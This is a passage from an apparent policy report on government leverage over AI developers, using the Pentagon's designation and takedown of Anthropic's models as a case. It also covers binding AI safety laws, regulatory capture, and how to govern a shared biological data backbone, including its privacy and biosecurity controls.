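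For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under FASCSA, but the wider ban on doing business with the company is blocked. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised that ban. Mondaq advises contractors that they don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

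On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and access returned on 30 June. The earlier designation had limited what the government and its contractors could buy, but the takedown affected private customers who had no part in any dispute.

A government needs some power to order a model taken down. If a model gives strangers reliable help with a biological weapon, officials can't wait weeks for a hearing. But a takedown also removes the model from defenders, such as a hospital security team that relies on it to find software flaws. Attackers may switch to another model more easily than the hospital can.

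The reason for the June order is disputed, which makes the order a weaker warning to other developers. If they don't know which ability, safeguard failure or event led to a takedown, they can't tell how to avoid one. They may delay a safe model or tell officials less about a dangerous one.

### The hold-up problem

When one side makes an investment that is valuable only within a particular relationship, the other side can demand better terms once the money is spent. Economists call this "hold-up". A company that expects this invests less, or not at all, even when the project would benefit both sides.

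Suppose an AI developer spends $50 million on a version of its model for classified networks. Nobody else wants this version. The government has promised to pay $80 million, so the company expects a profit of $30 million. After the company builds it, the government insists on new terms that leave the company with only $20 million, a loss of $30 million. The company may still accept, since $20 million is better than nothing. But it will build the next version only if it thinks the chance of the government changing the terms again is below 50%.

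Now suppose the government also designates the company a security risk when the company objects, and the designation costs the company $200 million in other business. The possible loss rises from $30 million to $230 million, so the project is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below about 11.5%. The government could make the project much more attractive by limiting itself to cancelling the contract and repaying the company's costs, so that the company would lose nothing if the deal fell through.

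Disclosure creates the same problem. A developer that tells officials its new model is unusually good at hacking helps them prepare, but also gives them a reason to restrict the model. The choice of officials can make developers more reluctant to report. Michael, who wrote the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic, is also designing the White House's reporting system for AI developers. Even if he handled every report fairly, a developer negotiating a Pentagon contract might prefer to tell someone else.

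Companies say they are worried. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the broader claim in Anthropic's rehearing request as a warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

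These statements come from companies and associations with an interest in the outcome, and nobody seems to have counted the firms that have since turned down government work. Anthropic itself kept cooperating, briefing senior officials on its Mythos model before the April launch of Project Glasswing and later giving government partners access. But a company whose model could help attackers has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so a smaller firm with less at stake might not do the same.

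The Pentagon could also reasonably fear hold-up. Once its staff and contractors have built their work around Claude, replacing it is slow (the department gave itself 180 days), and a supplier could use this dependence to demand new limits. The two sides could protect themselves by agreeing at the start which uses are forbidden, who can grant an exception and how quickly, and how long the supplier must keep the service running if the contract ends. The Pentagon could also keep a second supplier ready, though it would have to pay for two systems.

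### Why careful companies may want binding rules

Although the hold-up problem is a reason to limit compulsion, competition can make firms' promises unreliable. Suppose two developers are each about to release a model, and a month of extra testing would save each of them $50 million in accident costs. If both wait, each loses $20 million in sales, so each comes out $30 million ahead. If only one waits, its rival takes $100 million of its sales, leaving it $50 million worse off.

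Each developer does better by releasing at once, whatever the other does. Releasing immediately brings in $100 million instead of $30 million if the rival waits, and avoids a $50 million loss if it doesn't. So both skip the test, although both would prefer a rule that required it. Such a rule wouldn't be hold-up, because the developers would know about it before they invested and it would also apply to their competitors.

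Companies do miss deadlines they have promised to meet. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft ready by then, and it missed its own May deadline for the final version. The delay might reflect disorganisation as much as competition, but a regulator could have asked for an explanation in either case.

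The Pentagon dispute also shows how a supplier that insists on limits can lose business to a competitor. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo quoted in the court order, Amodei called the protections in that agreement "safety theater". He had a commercial reason to think so, and outsiders can't easily judge protections in a military contract. If Congress passed a law against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon would have to follow it whichever company it chose, and no supplier would lose business by insisting on that limit.

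### The White House accord and the binding laws

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord calls for an outside auditor, which California's law does not require. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it doesn't cover developers that didn't sign.

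| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| California's 2025 law | Developers of the largest models, with most duties reserved for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
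| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

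Illinois also has binding duties, so a developer that sells across the United States and Europe has to track several incident definitions and deadlines. A single federal standard would be cheaper to follow, but the public could lose protection if Congress set it lower than the state laws and overrode them. Regulators could keep the different laws but accept one common report form, which would remove much of the duplicated work.

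California's law also covers some risks before release. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This fills a gap in the voluntary testing agreements, though officials learn far less from a summary than from testing the model.

A binding law may be too weak to change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a developer whose rival waits gains $70 million by skipping the test. If a regulator catches one violation in five, the fine would have to exceed $350 million to remove that gain. A fine of $1 million would hardly matter, although bad publicity and lawsuits might. Under the EU law, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million. Fines that large could make companies more reluctant to volunteer information, so regulators should reserve them for concealment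 and repeated violations, and be lenient when a company promptly reports an honest mistake.

### Who benefits from being close to government

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, since an agency that relies on a few developers for models, technical staff and free computing may hesitate to punish any of them. Officials also hear constantly from the companies they work with, and rarely from start-ups or people harmed by an AI system.

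Compliance costs also favor large firms. A cost of $5 million a year is 0.025% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 10% for one earning $50 million. An established company may therefore support a strict rule both because it improves safety and because it keeps competitors out. California's revenue threshold spares small firms most of the burden. But a small developer can build a dangerous biological model, so the basic duty to report a serious danger should depend on what the model can do, not on the developer's revenue.

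Access to the President can matter as much as cost. The six signatories of the accord could discuss their obligations directly with the White House, while smaller developers could not. A company can also lose government favour for its opinions. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he announced the ban on it. If officials can punish one company for its views, they can also overlook another's safety failures because they like its views. Either way, companies have a reason to put effort into politics that could have gone into safety.

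Private negotiations can also leave the public out of decisions that affect everyone. Amodei and Michael argued about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons by emailing each other draft contract language. AFPI is right that a company's executives aren't accountable to voters for how a country fights, but voters also can't hold officials accountable for terms they never see. Congress could set the main limits in public and leave the technical details to the contracts.

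Several measures would make capture less likely without ending cooperation. Agencies could publish the unclassified parts of their agreements and admit any company that meets stated criteria. They could also bar officials from regulating a company while those officials are negotiating to buy from it. In the Anthropic case, Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael supplied it while he was still negotiating the contract.

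### Five rules for compulsion

These rules are meant to let a company predict what will happen if it cooperates. They should make punishment unlikely for a company that behaves well and limit what it loses if officials make a mistake.

- Stated triggers: the government says beforehand what conduct or danger will lead to an order. "A model gives untrained users working instructions for a listed pathogen" is a usable trigger, while "we no longer trust the company" is not.
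- Evidence shown: the company sees the facts behind the order, with a summary of any secret parts. A few cleared employees or an independent expert could check the rest.
- Notice: the company gets a chance to answer before the order takes effect, except in a real emergency.
- Appeal: someone other than the official who issued the order can overturn it quickly.
- An end date: the order lapses unless the government shows that it is still necessary.

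An order should also go no further than the danger requires. If the danger comes from a model's answers about biology, the government could ask the developer to block those answers before taking the whole model away from programmers and hospitals.

The EU AI Act follows some of these rules. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the market. Before it fines a company under these provisions, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. This is slower than an American order, but a company can predict how the process will go.

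The Anthropic designation does badly on most of the five criteria. The threat on 24 February made refusing a contract term the trigger for designation, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the laws allow that. Hegseth announced the designation before Michael had written the assessment meant to justify it. The ultimatum warned Anthropic of punishment, but the company learned the factual claims against it only after it had sued. The designation also has no end date.

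Under FASCSA, an excluded company can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic did so, but the court took 200 days to rule. A large developer could survive that wait, but a biotech start-up with nine months of cash would have spent most of it before the ruling.

The June takedown was shorter, which matters a great deal to customers, but that alone doesn't prove it was fair. If Anthropic knew on 12 June what it had to fix and when the order would lapse, the government met part of the test, even though it acted abruptly. If Anthropic had to bargain for its models without knowing either, other developers will fear the same treatment despite the quick return.

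Congress could let officials order an emergency takedown at once but require them to give the company their evidence within three days. The order would expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the June order to a judge by 26 June to keep the models offline until the 30th.

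## Building a shared biological data backbone

A data backbone would give companies, universities and agencies shared storage, standards, access rules and computing for the same biological data. AI models for biology need companies to label their experiments the same way for years. Although a government can order a company to hand over a document, it can't usefully order such long, tedious cooperation. A backbone might also hold firms' interest better than a channel for threat reports, because their scientists could use it every day.

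### Why no single firm has enough data

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind couldn't have repeated all that laboratory work. The archive was also unusually tidy because everyone recorded structures in a common format.

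Most biological data are messy. Suppose one laboratory measures how well an enzyme works at 25°C, another measures a slightly different enzyme at 37°C, and neither records the temperature. A model trained on both results might treat an effect of temperature as an effect of the enzyme's sequence. Collecting more data of this kind would reinforce the error.

*Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, a chapter of the April 2025 report from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, found that even laboratories within one organisation arrange their data differently. Answering a single question can take a researcher months. The commission, which Congress created, wants NIST to define "AI-ready" biological data. At a minimum, such data would include the raw measurements, the experimental controls, and a machine-readable description. The data would also have to be accessible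 to other researchers' software within a year of collection.

A large drug company may have better records than a university, but they cover the molecules and diseases it works on. Just Security's *America's Key to Biotechnology Leadership?* argues that most American investment in AI and biotechnology goes to medicine, leaving too little data for agriculture, energy and defence. Collecting more of the same data won't fix this, because adding the same protein from thousands of well-studied species teaches a model little but costs as much as collecting something new. The article therefore recommends commissioning datasets specifically to train AI, instead of relying on data researchers collected for other purposes.

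Companies hold a lot of information about failures, which scientific papers tend to leave out. A model trained on 1,000 molecules that worked and none that failed can't learn to tell the two apart. But a record of failures shows competitors which ideas to avoid, so a company has good reason to keep it secret.

### Four questions about ownership

People who support or oppose "federal ownership" of biological data may be arguing about different things. The phrase runs together four questions:

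- Who owns the infrastructure, meaning the computers, storage and software?
- Who owns the data? American law doesn't treat bare facts as property, so in practice this means who controls the copies through contracts and trade secrecy. Patients also have a say through the consent they gave.
- Who sets the access rules and decides whether a particular person may use the data?
- Who pays to create the data and keep them usable?

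UK Biobank, a British charity, holds and controls health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers and decides who may use it. Researchers analyse the data on Amazon's cloud computers, and drug companies have paid for much of the genetic work. The arrangement depends largely on this division of roles, which the label "public" or "private" would hide.

The table gives the usual answers for four designs.

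| Design | Infrastructure | Data | Access rules | Main payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ownership with an industry consortium | Government | Agencies and contributors | Government, with advice from companies | Taxpayers, with company contributions |
| Federated access | Each data holder | Each data holder | Each holder, under a common agreement | Each holder, with shared coordination costs |
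| Independent non-profit | The non-profit, or a cloud company it hires | The non-profit or the contributors | The non-profit's board | Grants, charities, companies and user fees |
| Private ownership with government as customer | A company | The company, subject to its customers' consent | The company, within its contracts | Investors and customers, including government |

### Federal ownership with companies as contributors

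NSCEB's main proposal is the Web of Biological Data, a single website where researchers could find and use biological data from many sources. It would start with data from federally funded research and might later add data from other sources. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, and Senator Alex Padilla first tried to attach the idea to the annual defence bill in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025).

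Members of both parties introduced a separate bill, the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 11 June 2026. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) lists companion bills to sequence wildlife on public lands, build a network of automated laboratories and write standards for AI-ready data. As of August, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action on the bill beyond its introduction. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it, alone or as part of a larger bill, before the current session ends in early January 2027.

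The Secretary of Energy would choose a national laboratory by competition to run the Web. The laboratory would have two years to test a first version with a few kinds of data, and five years to open a full version to American researchers. It could store data or connect users to existing databases, so the bill would allow agencies to keep their own data.

Companies would get four seats on a 12-member advisory board. The laboratory's director would chair the board, even though the board's duties include overseeing the project that the director runs. Companies could therefore warn about a bad decision but not stop it. The bill also exempts the board from the usual transparency rules for federal advisory committees. Companies could then speak more frankly about their data, but patients and smaller firms would find it harder to learn what the board had recommended.

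The bill would authorise $500 million over five years, with $340 million in the first three years and $80 million in each of the next two. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The laboratory could sign cost-sharing agreements with companies and charities, but the bill promises contributors no special benefits. A drug company that spent $10 million preparing its records for the Web would get the same access as a competitor that spent nothing. The company might also worry that the Food and Drug Administration would find an embarrassing safety result in the records. Existing privacy and confidentiality rules would still apply, but the bill adds no new limit on what regulators may do with contributed data.

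#### The Genesis Mission

A broader federal system already exists under the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The order directs the Department of Energy to run a platform that combines supercomputers, AI models and scientific data, including proprietary data. Biotechnology is one of the mission's priority fields.

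Companies take part mainly through a consortium. The Department of Energy arranged for TechWerx, run by the research organisation RTI International, to administer it. One of the consortium's working groups deals with data standards. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. Industry partners have promised the wider mission $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help.

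Some of these contributions are investments. Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. An executive at the technology company Thoughtworks told Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, that companies are contributing now in the hope of later revenue. That motive is reasonable, and a government can plan around it, but these companies may withdraw if the revenue doesn't come. The donors to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab could also withdraw.

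The executive order directed the Department of Energy to write clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. The department's *Genesis Mission Funding Agreement*, a template for awards, leaves the division of intellectual property to a separate agreement for each project. This lets a company bargain for terms that suit it. It also favours companies with good lawyers, and a start-up that joins three projects may have to negotiate three times. A standard default, which the parties could change if they all agreed, would spare the start-up most of that work.

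Genesis has attracted companies faster than the Web of Biological Data has moved through Congress, but it covers everything from fusion to spacecraft, so biology has to compete for attention. The National Science Foundation's part may matter most for a data backbone. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the foundation is putting $100 million into AI-ready datasets modelled on the Protein Data Bank. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is running a biomedical branch, the Bio Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

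### Leaving the data where they are

Under federated access, data stay with their holders, and analyses run where the data are stored. Judd (2026) asks Congress to fund a pilot of this approach in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). The Department of Energy would lead it, and the NIH and the Department of Agriculture would contribute datasets ranging from identifiable human genomes to harmless environmental samples. Nobody is running this pilot yet.

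Each agency would keep control of its own data and security, while researchers would search all the agencies' data through one website. Judd thinks this would avoid the custody disputes that discourage agencies from joining. A researcher studying microbes may now have to deal with ten or more databases, each with its own format and approval process. Judd would replace the separate approval processes with a single check of the researcher's credentials and one standard agreement on how researchers may use federal data.

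Drug companies have already tried a more demanding version, in which competitors train a model together without showing each other their data. The largest public test was MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022. Ten companies took part, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. They had results on more than 21 million molecules, and no company wanted the others to see its own. The training worked roughly like this:

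1. Every company received the same starting model.
2. Each company trained the model on its own data, behind its own security.
3. It sent back changes to the shared part of the model, in encrypted form, but not the data. It kept the part that made predictions about its own tests.
4. The system combined the ten sets of changes into a better shared model and sent that to everyone. The companies then repeated the process.

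The gains were modest. The shared models were about 4% better than models each company trained alone at sorting molecules into active and inactive, and about 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. They were also about 10% better at making confident predictions about unfamiliar kinds of molecule. Every company benefited, and the gains were larger for predicting drug safety and how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less each time.

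The project cost about €18 million, including €8 million from the European Union. A small improvement in predictions might easily be worth €1 million to a company that spends billions on research, especially if it helps the company drop one unsafe drug early. But this is a guess, because MELLODDY measured predictions and not whether they led to new medicines. The companies were also large and already had plenty of data. A small firm might gain more from the shared model while contributing less to it, which could make the others reluctant to let it join.

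In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and several other companies began a similar project to improve OpenFold3, an open model that predicts how proteins bind to possible drugs. Binding is a sensible focus because companies have many unpublished structures of proteins bound to possible drugs, which aren't in the Protein Data Bank.

Federated training still requires common standards. If one company records a dose in milligrams and another in moles, the combined model will learn false patterns. The MELLODDY companies had to process their records with the same software before training. Mistakes are also harder to find in data that nobody else can look at, and a careless or dishonest member could make the shared model worse. A federated system therefore needs to test each contribution, for example by checking whether the model gets better or worse without it.

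### An independent non-profit

UK Biobank has repeatedly persuaded drug companies to pay for data that their rivals can later use. Public bodies and charities had already recruited the volunteers and stored their samples, so the companies could add to a valuable existing resource.

| Project | Companies | Funding | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencing the genes that code for proteins, expanded in 2018 | Regeneron leading a group of drug companies | $10 million each from five companies that joined Regeneron at the expansion | 6 to 12 months |
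| Sequencing whole genomes, from 2019 | Four: Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson | £200 million, half of it from the companies and half from the British government and the Wellcome Trust | 9 months |
| Measuring proteins in blood, expanded in 2025 | 14 | A group of companies is funding the first 300,000 samples | 9 months |

After the early-access period, approved researchers anywhere can apply to use the data, including those at companies that paid nothing. Judd reports that work with UK Biobank has led to more than 18,000 peer-reviewed publications. That total covers all of its data, not just the parts that companies paid for, but other researchers could hardly have produced so many papers if the funders had kept the data to themselves.

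#### Why nine months can be enough

A hypothetical example shows why early access matters so much. Ten drug companies can each pay $10 million to create a dataset worth $30 million to each of them. If all ten pay, each has a net gain of $20 million. Suppose also that a charity will cover one company's share if it drops out, and that everyone gets the data as soon as it is ready.

A company that pays gains $20 million, while one that drops out gains $30 million, so each would like the other nine to pay. If they all wait, nobody creates the data and no company gains anything. This is free-riding again, but here the organisers can fix it without a subsidy or an order.

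They can give paying companies access to the data nine months early. If that head start is worth $12 million to each of them, a company that pays then gains $32 million, compared with $30 million for one that drops out. Everyone else still gets the data after the nine months.

| A company's choice when the other nine pay | Data public at once | Early access for payers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $10 million | Gains $20 million | Gains $32 million |
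| Drop out | Gains $30 million | Gains $30 million |

The margin is small, and the company would go back to waiting if the head start were worth only $9 million. The head start may also be worth less when more competitors have it, because being one of ten companies with early data is a smaller advantage than being one of two. An organiser could respond by lengthening the head start or limiting the number of members, but either change would make the arrangement worse for everybody else.

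During the nine months of early access, a company can file patents on the best discoveries, while a university team that might have found a treatment has to wait. The organisers should therefore keep this period as short as they can while still attracting enough paying companies. They should also exempt data that matter in an emergency, because nine months is a reasonable wait for data on heart disease but far too long for data on a new pathogen.

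Another solution is to start the project only if all ten companies sign. Each company would then be choosing between a gain of $20 million and nothing, so it would pay even if the data became public immediately. But a single company that wasn't interested, or was bluffing to get a discount, could block the other nine. Early access is more robust because the project can go ahead even if one company refuses.

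NSCEB's definition of AI-ready data allows up to a year between collecting federally funded data and making them available, which would leave room for a nine-month head start if the organisers processed the data quickly. The Web of Biological Data bill could offer companies this head start in return for their money, at no direct cost to the taxpayer.

#### Would an American version work?

A non-profit can look more neutral to companies than an agency or a competitor, but it still depends on its funders. UK Biobank, a charity, was also able to follow its volunteers' health for years because Britain's National Health Service holds medical records for almost the whole population. That advantage would be hard to copy quickly in the United States, where people change insurers and hospitals and their records are scattered.

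The NIH's All of Us programme is the nearest American equivalent, with more than 750,000 participants, but the government runs it. An American non-profit could instead start with data that doesn't require following patients, such as data on enzymes or crops.

Sherwood Randall recommends a middle course, a public-private National Institute for Bioresilience with its own computing and data. It would build advanced AI models for biology, keep studying new threats and speed up work on treatments. The report also proposes a separate federal office to govern biological data. That separation is sensible because an institute that wants more data for its models shouldn't decide by itself which data are too dangerous to use. But "public-private" could describe a federal laboratory with company members or a non-profit with officials on its board. The law creating the institute would have to settle all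 four ownership questions so that companies know what they are joining.

### Buying access from a private owner

A government could also leave everything to a company and buy what it needs. This is quick, and the company bears the cost of collecting data that turn out to be useless. It also suits an agency that needs an answer once, such as which known enzymes break down a certain plastic, and has no reason to maintain a database.

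The genetic testing company 23andMe shows how an exclusive deal can limit access to biological data. Millions of customers paid it to analyse their DNA, and many agreed to let researchers use the results. In 2018 GSK invested $300 million in the company and became its exclusive partner for finding new drug targets. Other drug companies couldn't buy the same access, even if it might have helped them or patients.

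When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its most valuable asset was the genetic data of about 15 million people. A non-profit led by one of its founders bought the business for $305 million. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but customers had not chosen the new owner when they sent in their samples. A government that relied on such a company could see the data sold to an owner it trusted less.

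A contract could reduce this risk by requiring the company to keep a current copy of the data with a neutral custodian, who would release it to the government if the company failed or broke the agreement. The contract could also require a common file format and give the government the right to approve any buyer. These terms would raise the price, and a company with many other customers might refuse them.

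A country can use different designs for different kinds of data. Data that taxpayers have funded fit a federal system, since no company needs a reward for sharing them. Companies' secret test results fit federated training. A non-profit with early access works best for new data that several companies want but none would pay for alone, and an agency can buy minor or urgent items from whoever has them. NIST could set common standards for all four designs so that researchers could combine the results.

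### Privacy and biological danger

A biological dataset can be sensitive because it exposes private information or because it could help someone build a weapon, and the two risks are unrelated. A file of patients' genomes may be useless for building a weapon but could reveal that a named person has a high risk of dementia. Measurements of how mutations change a virus involve no patients but could be very dangerous. Most data, such as the genome of a common grass, pose neither risk. Using a single "sensitive" label for all of these would either restrict harmless data needlessly or leave dangerous virus data too easy to obtain.

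Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other universities proposed a scale for the biological danger in *Science* in February 2026. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels borrow the idea of biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories according to the germs inside. Roughly, the levels are:

- Level 0: the great majority of biological data, which anyone could use without restriction.
- Level 1: data that reveal general patterns in viruses. Users would register.
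- Level 2: data on traits of animal viruses, such as the ability to jump between species.
- Level 3: data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or escape vaccines.
- Level 4: data on enhanced human viruses, such as changes that make one more contagious. These would have the strictest controls.

At the higher levels, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. The proposal focuses on new data because it is too late to withdraw what is already public. As Judd notes, the US rules on the most dangerous pathogens restrict possession of the physical organism but not access to its genetic sequence, and many of these sequences are freely available.

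Experience with Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, suggests that the levels might still make a difference. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data, and the model made poor predictions about them. Other researchers later improved these predictions somewhat by retraining the model on about a hundred human viruses. Leaving data out therefore weakens a model, but only until someone who has the data adds them back. Measurements of what each mutation does are more informative than sequences and expensive to produce, so controlling new ones could slow an attacker even if every sequence stays public.

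The controls would also slow vaccine researchers, who need much the same measurements, and would do little if a laboratory in another country published similar data. An approval body could clear known vaccine teams in advance, as an AI developer might clear users for trusted access. International agreement would be harder, since a country that lags in biology may see the rules as a way to keep it behind.

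#### One target or many

Judd warns that records which are harmless alone may, when databases are combined, identify a patient or help someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics. For example, a hospital file might give a patient's birth year and rare disease, and a family-tree website might name people with similar DNA. Someone with both could work out who the patient is. She can't change her DNA as she would a stolen password, and her brother's privacy suffers too.

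A central store is also an obvious target. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten databases of equal size each have a 2% chance of a breach every year. The chance of at least one breach in a year is about 18%, and on average thieves steal 2% of all the records each year. Moving everything to one well-defended site with a 1% annual chance of a breach cuts that average to 1%, but a breach there exposes all the records at once. If the combined records do three times as much harm as the same records stolen separately, the central site is the worse choice.

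Federated access avoids that single store, but it isn't completely safe. A skilled attacker can sometimes tell from a trained model whether a particular record was in its training data, and someone who takes over the shared search page could reach many databases through it. Connections between accounts widened a 2023 breach at 23andMe. Hackers used stolen passwords to get into about 14,000 accounts, then used a feature that connected customers to their relatives to get information about 6.9 million people.

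All of Us offers a practical compromise that Judd wants to extend to other kinds of data. Users of individual-level data must belong to an approved institution, take ethics training and sign an agreement. They do all sensitive work on the programme's own computers, where managers can see what each user does. The Web of Biological Data bill would also have an outside body assess security regularly. Another bill, from September 2026, would have CISA treat systems that hold genetic data as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA would also consult biotech companies on how to protect these systems.

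#### Who abroad may use the data

NSCEB complains that China uses the world's public biological data while closing off its own. The bill would therefore restrict access for adversarial countries and for any country that doesn't share data in return. The Secretary of Energy would decide which countries those are. The NIH already took a similar step in April 2025, when it stopped giving institutions in China and several other countries access to its controlled databases.

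It is fair to demand reciprocity from a rich country with a large biotech industry, but less fair to demand it from a poor one that has little to share because it can't afford sequencing machines. A new pathogen might also appear first in a poor country, whose scientists would need the American data to recognise it. The secretary could accept samples, outbreak reports or scientific work as a country's contribution.

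A determined spy can also evade nationality restrictions through a front company or a stolen American account. Monitoring how people use the data may help more. If a crop scientist suddenly requests thousands of human genomes, the managers should call her, regardless of her nationality.

### Objections to federal control

A shared database needs steady funding, but federal budgets change every year. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year. FedScoop reports that a Senate draft would allow up to about $468 million for work related to Genesis, and that a stopgap law funding the department expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis mission, described it as "limited by funding". A company deciding whether to spend two years reformatting its data would take this uncertainty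 into account.

The money may also come from other science. In an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A government that paid for a data platform by cutting experiments would have better tools for handling data but less new data to use them on.

Supporters of a federal system can reply that other owners have money problems too, as 23andMe's bankruptcy showed. Government is also the only likely long-term funder for data with no obvious commercial use, such as the genomes of wild plants. It could make its promise more credible by reserving enough money for several years of basic maintenance before inviting companies to contribute. Running an existing database costs far less than building one, so even a modest reserve could sustain it through a budget cut.

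Political interference is harder to guard against. In early 2025 federal health agencies took down web pages and datasets to comply with a presidential order about gender, and a judge ordered them to restore some of the material. A future administration could remove data on vaccines, or deny access to a university it disliked. Congress could require agencies to give public notice and reasons before removing a dataset, and could pay two institutions outside the government to keep copies of all data that is safe to publish. Federated access also helps, because officials can't delete data that other institutions hold.

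Companies and scientists also fear slow access. An official who approves the wrong person may lose her job, but she is rarely punished for keeping a good researcher waiting six months. The law could set a deadline, such as 20 working days, after which a low-risk request is approved automatically. Requests for dangerous data should also have a deadline, but those still undecided when it passes should go to a senior official. Under Judd's plan, most researchers would never have to wait, since they could use the great majority of data after accepting standard terms online.

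### Objections to industry control

If companies run the backbone, users may find it hard to switch providers. The data might be in a format that only one company's software reads well, and researchers would have spent years writing programs to match. The company could then raise its prices. Even a federal or non-profit system could face this problem if it relies on donated cloud computing. The organisers can protect themselves by using open formats and practising a move to a second provider before they need one. Moving 5% of the data each year as a test would show whether switching is possible.

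Companies often build better software than agencies do, and defenders of industry control argue that this is worth some dependence. That is a fair reason to hire a company to run the computers, but it doesn't follow that the company should also own the data or choose the users.

Small firms are most at risk. A start-up can't pay $10 million to join a consortium, and it could run out of cash during the nine-month wait. Its larger rivals could use their head start to patent the discovery it was working on. The founding members could also write technical standards that suit their own equipment, or admit new members only on terms that a small firm can't meet.

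The large companies can answer that the data wouldn't exist without their money, so the start-up is better off waiting nine months for it than never getting it. That is true if the project depended on them. When companies pay only half, as they did for UK Biobank's whole genomes, the other funders can ask for more. They could set membership fees according to revenue, so that a firm with $2 million in the bank might pay $20,000 for the same early access as a company paying $10 million. Admitting a few start-ups wouldn't much reduce the value of the large companies' head start. The fee should depend on the revenue of the whole corporate group, so that a large company can't join cheaply through a small subsidiary.

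## Reducing dependence on foreign biotech suppliers

Moving drug production to a new supplier takes much longer than moving research data kept in an open format, which a research group can do fairly quickly. The new manufacturer has to learn the process, show that its product matches the old one and get a regulator's approval. If the only approved factory is abroad, a foreign government can stop the supply, and patients may wait years for a replacement. American officials worry mainly about China, whose contractors develop, test and make drugs for many American companies.

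### Finding and ranking a dependence

An official can start with a product that people need, such as a common antibiotic, and list every input used to make it. For each input, the official needs to know how many companies supply it, which countries they are in, how much stock exists and how long it would take to qualify a replacement supplier.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a single factory in China makes an antibiotic's active ingredient, drug companies hold a six-month supply, and qualifying a new maker takes 24 months. If the factory stopped deliveries, patients would go without the antibiotic for 18 months. Holding another six months of stock or qualifying the new maker six months sooner would each shorten that gap to 12 months, but faster qualification might cost much less.

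The length of the gap isn't enough to rank one dependence against another, as these invented cases show.

| Input, each from one Chinese supplier | Stock | Time to qualify a replacement | Gap | Effect of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic ingredient | 6 months | 24 months | 18 months | Most patients can take another antibiotic |
| Leukaemia drug ingredient | 4 months | 16 months | 12 months | Patients have no equivalent treatment |
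| Chemicals for a DNA sequencer | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | Laboratories use other machines and work more slowly |

The leukaemia drug should come first, even though its gap is shorter than the antibiotic's. The official should also judge how likely each supplier is to stop supplying.

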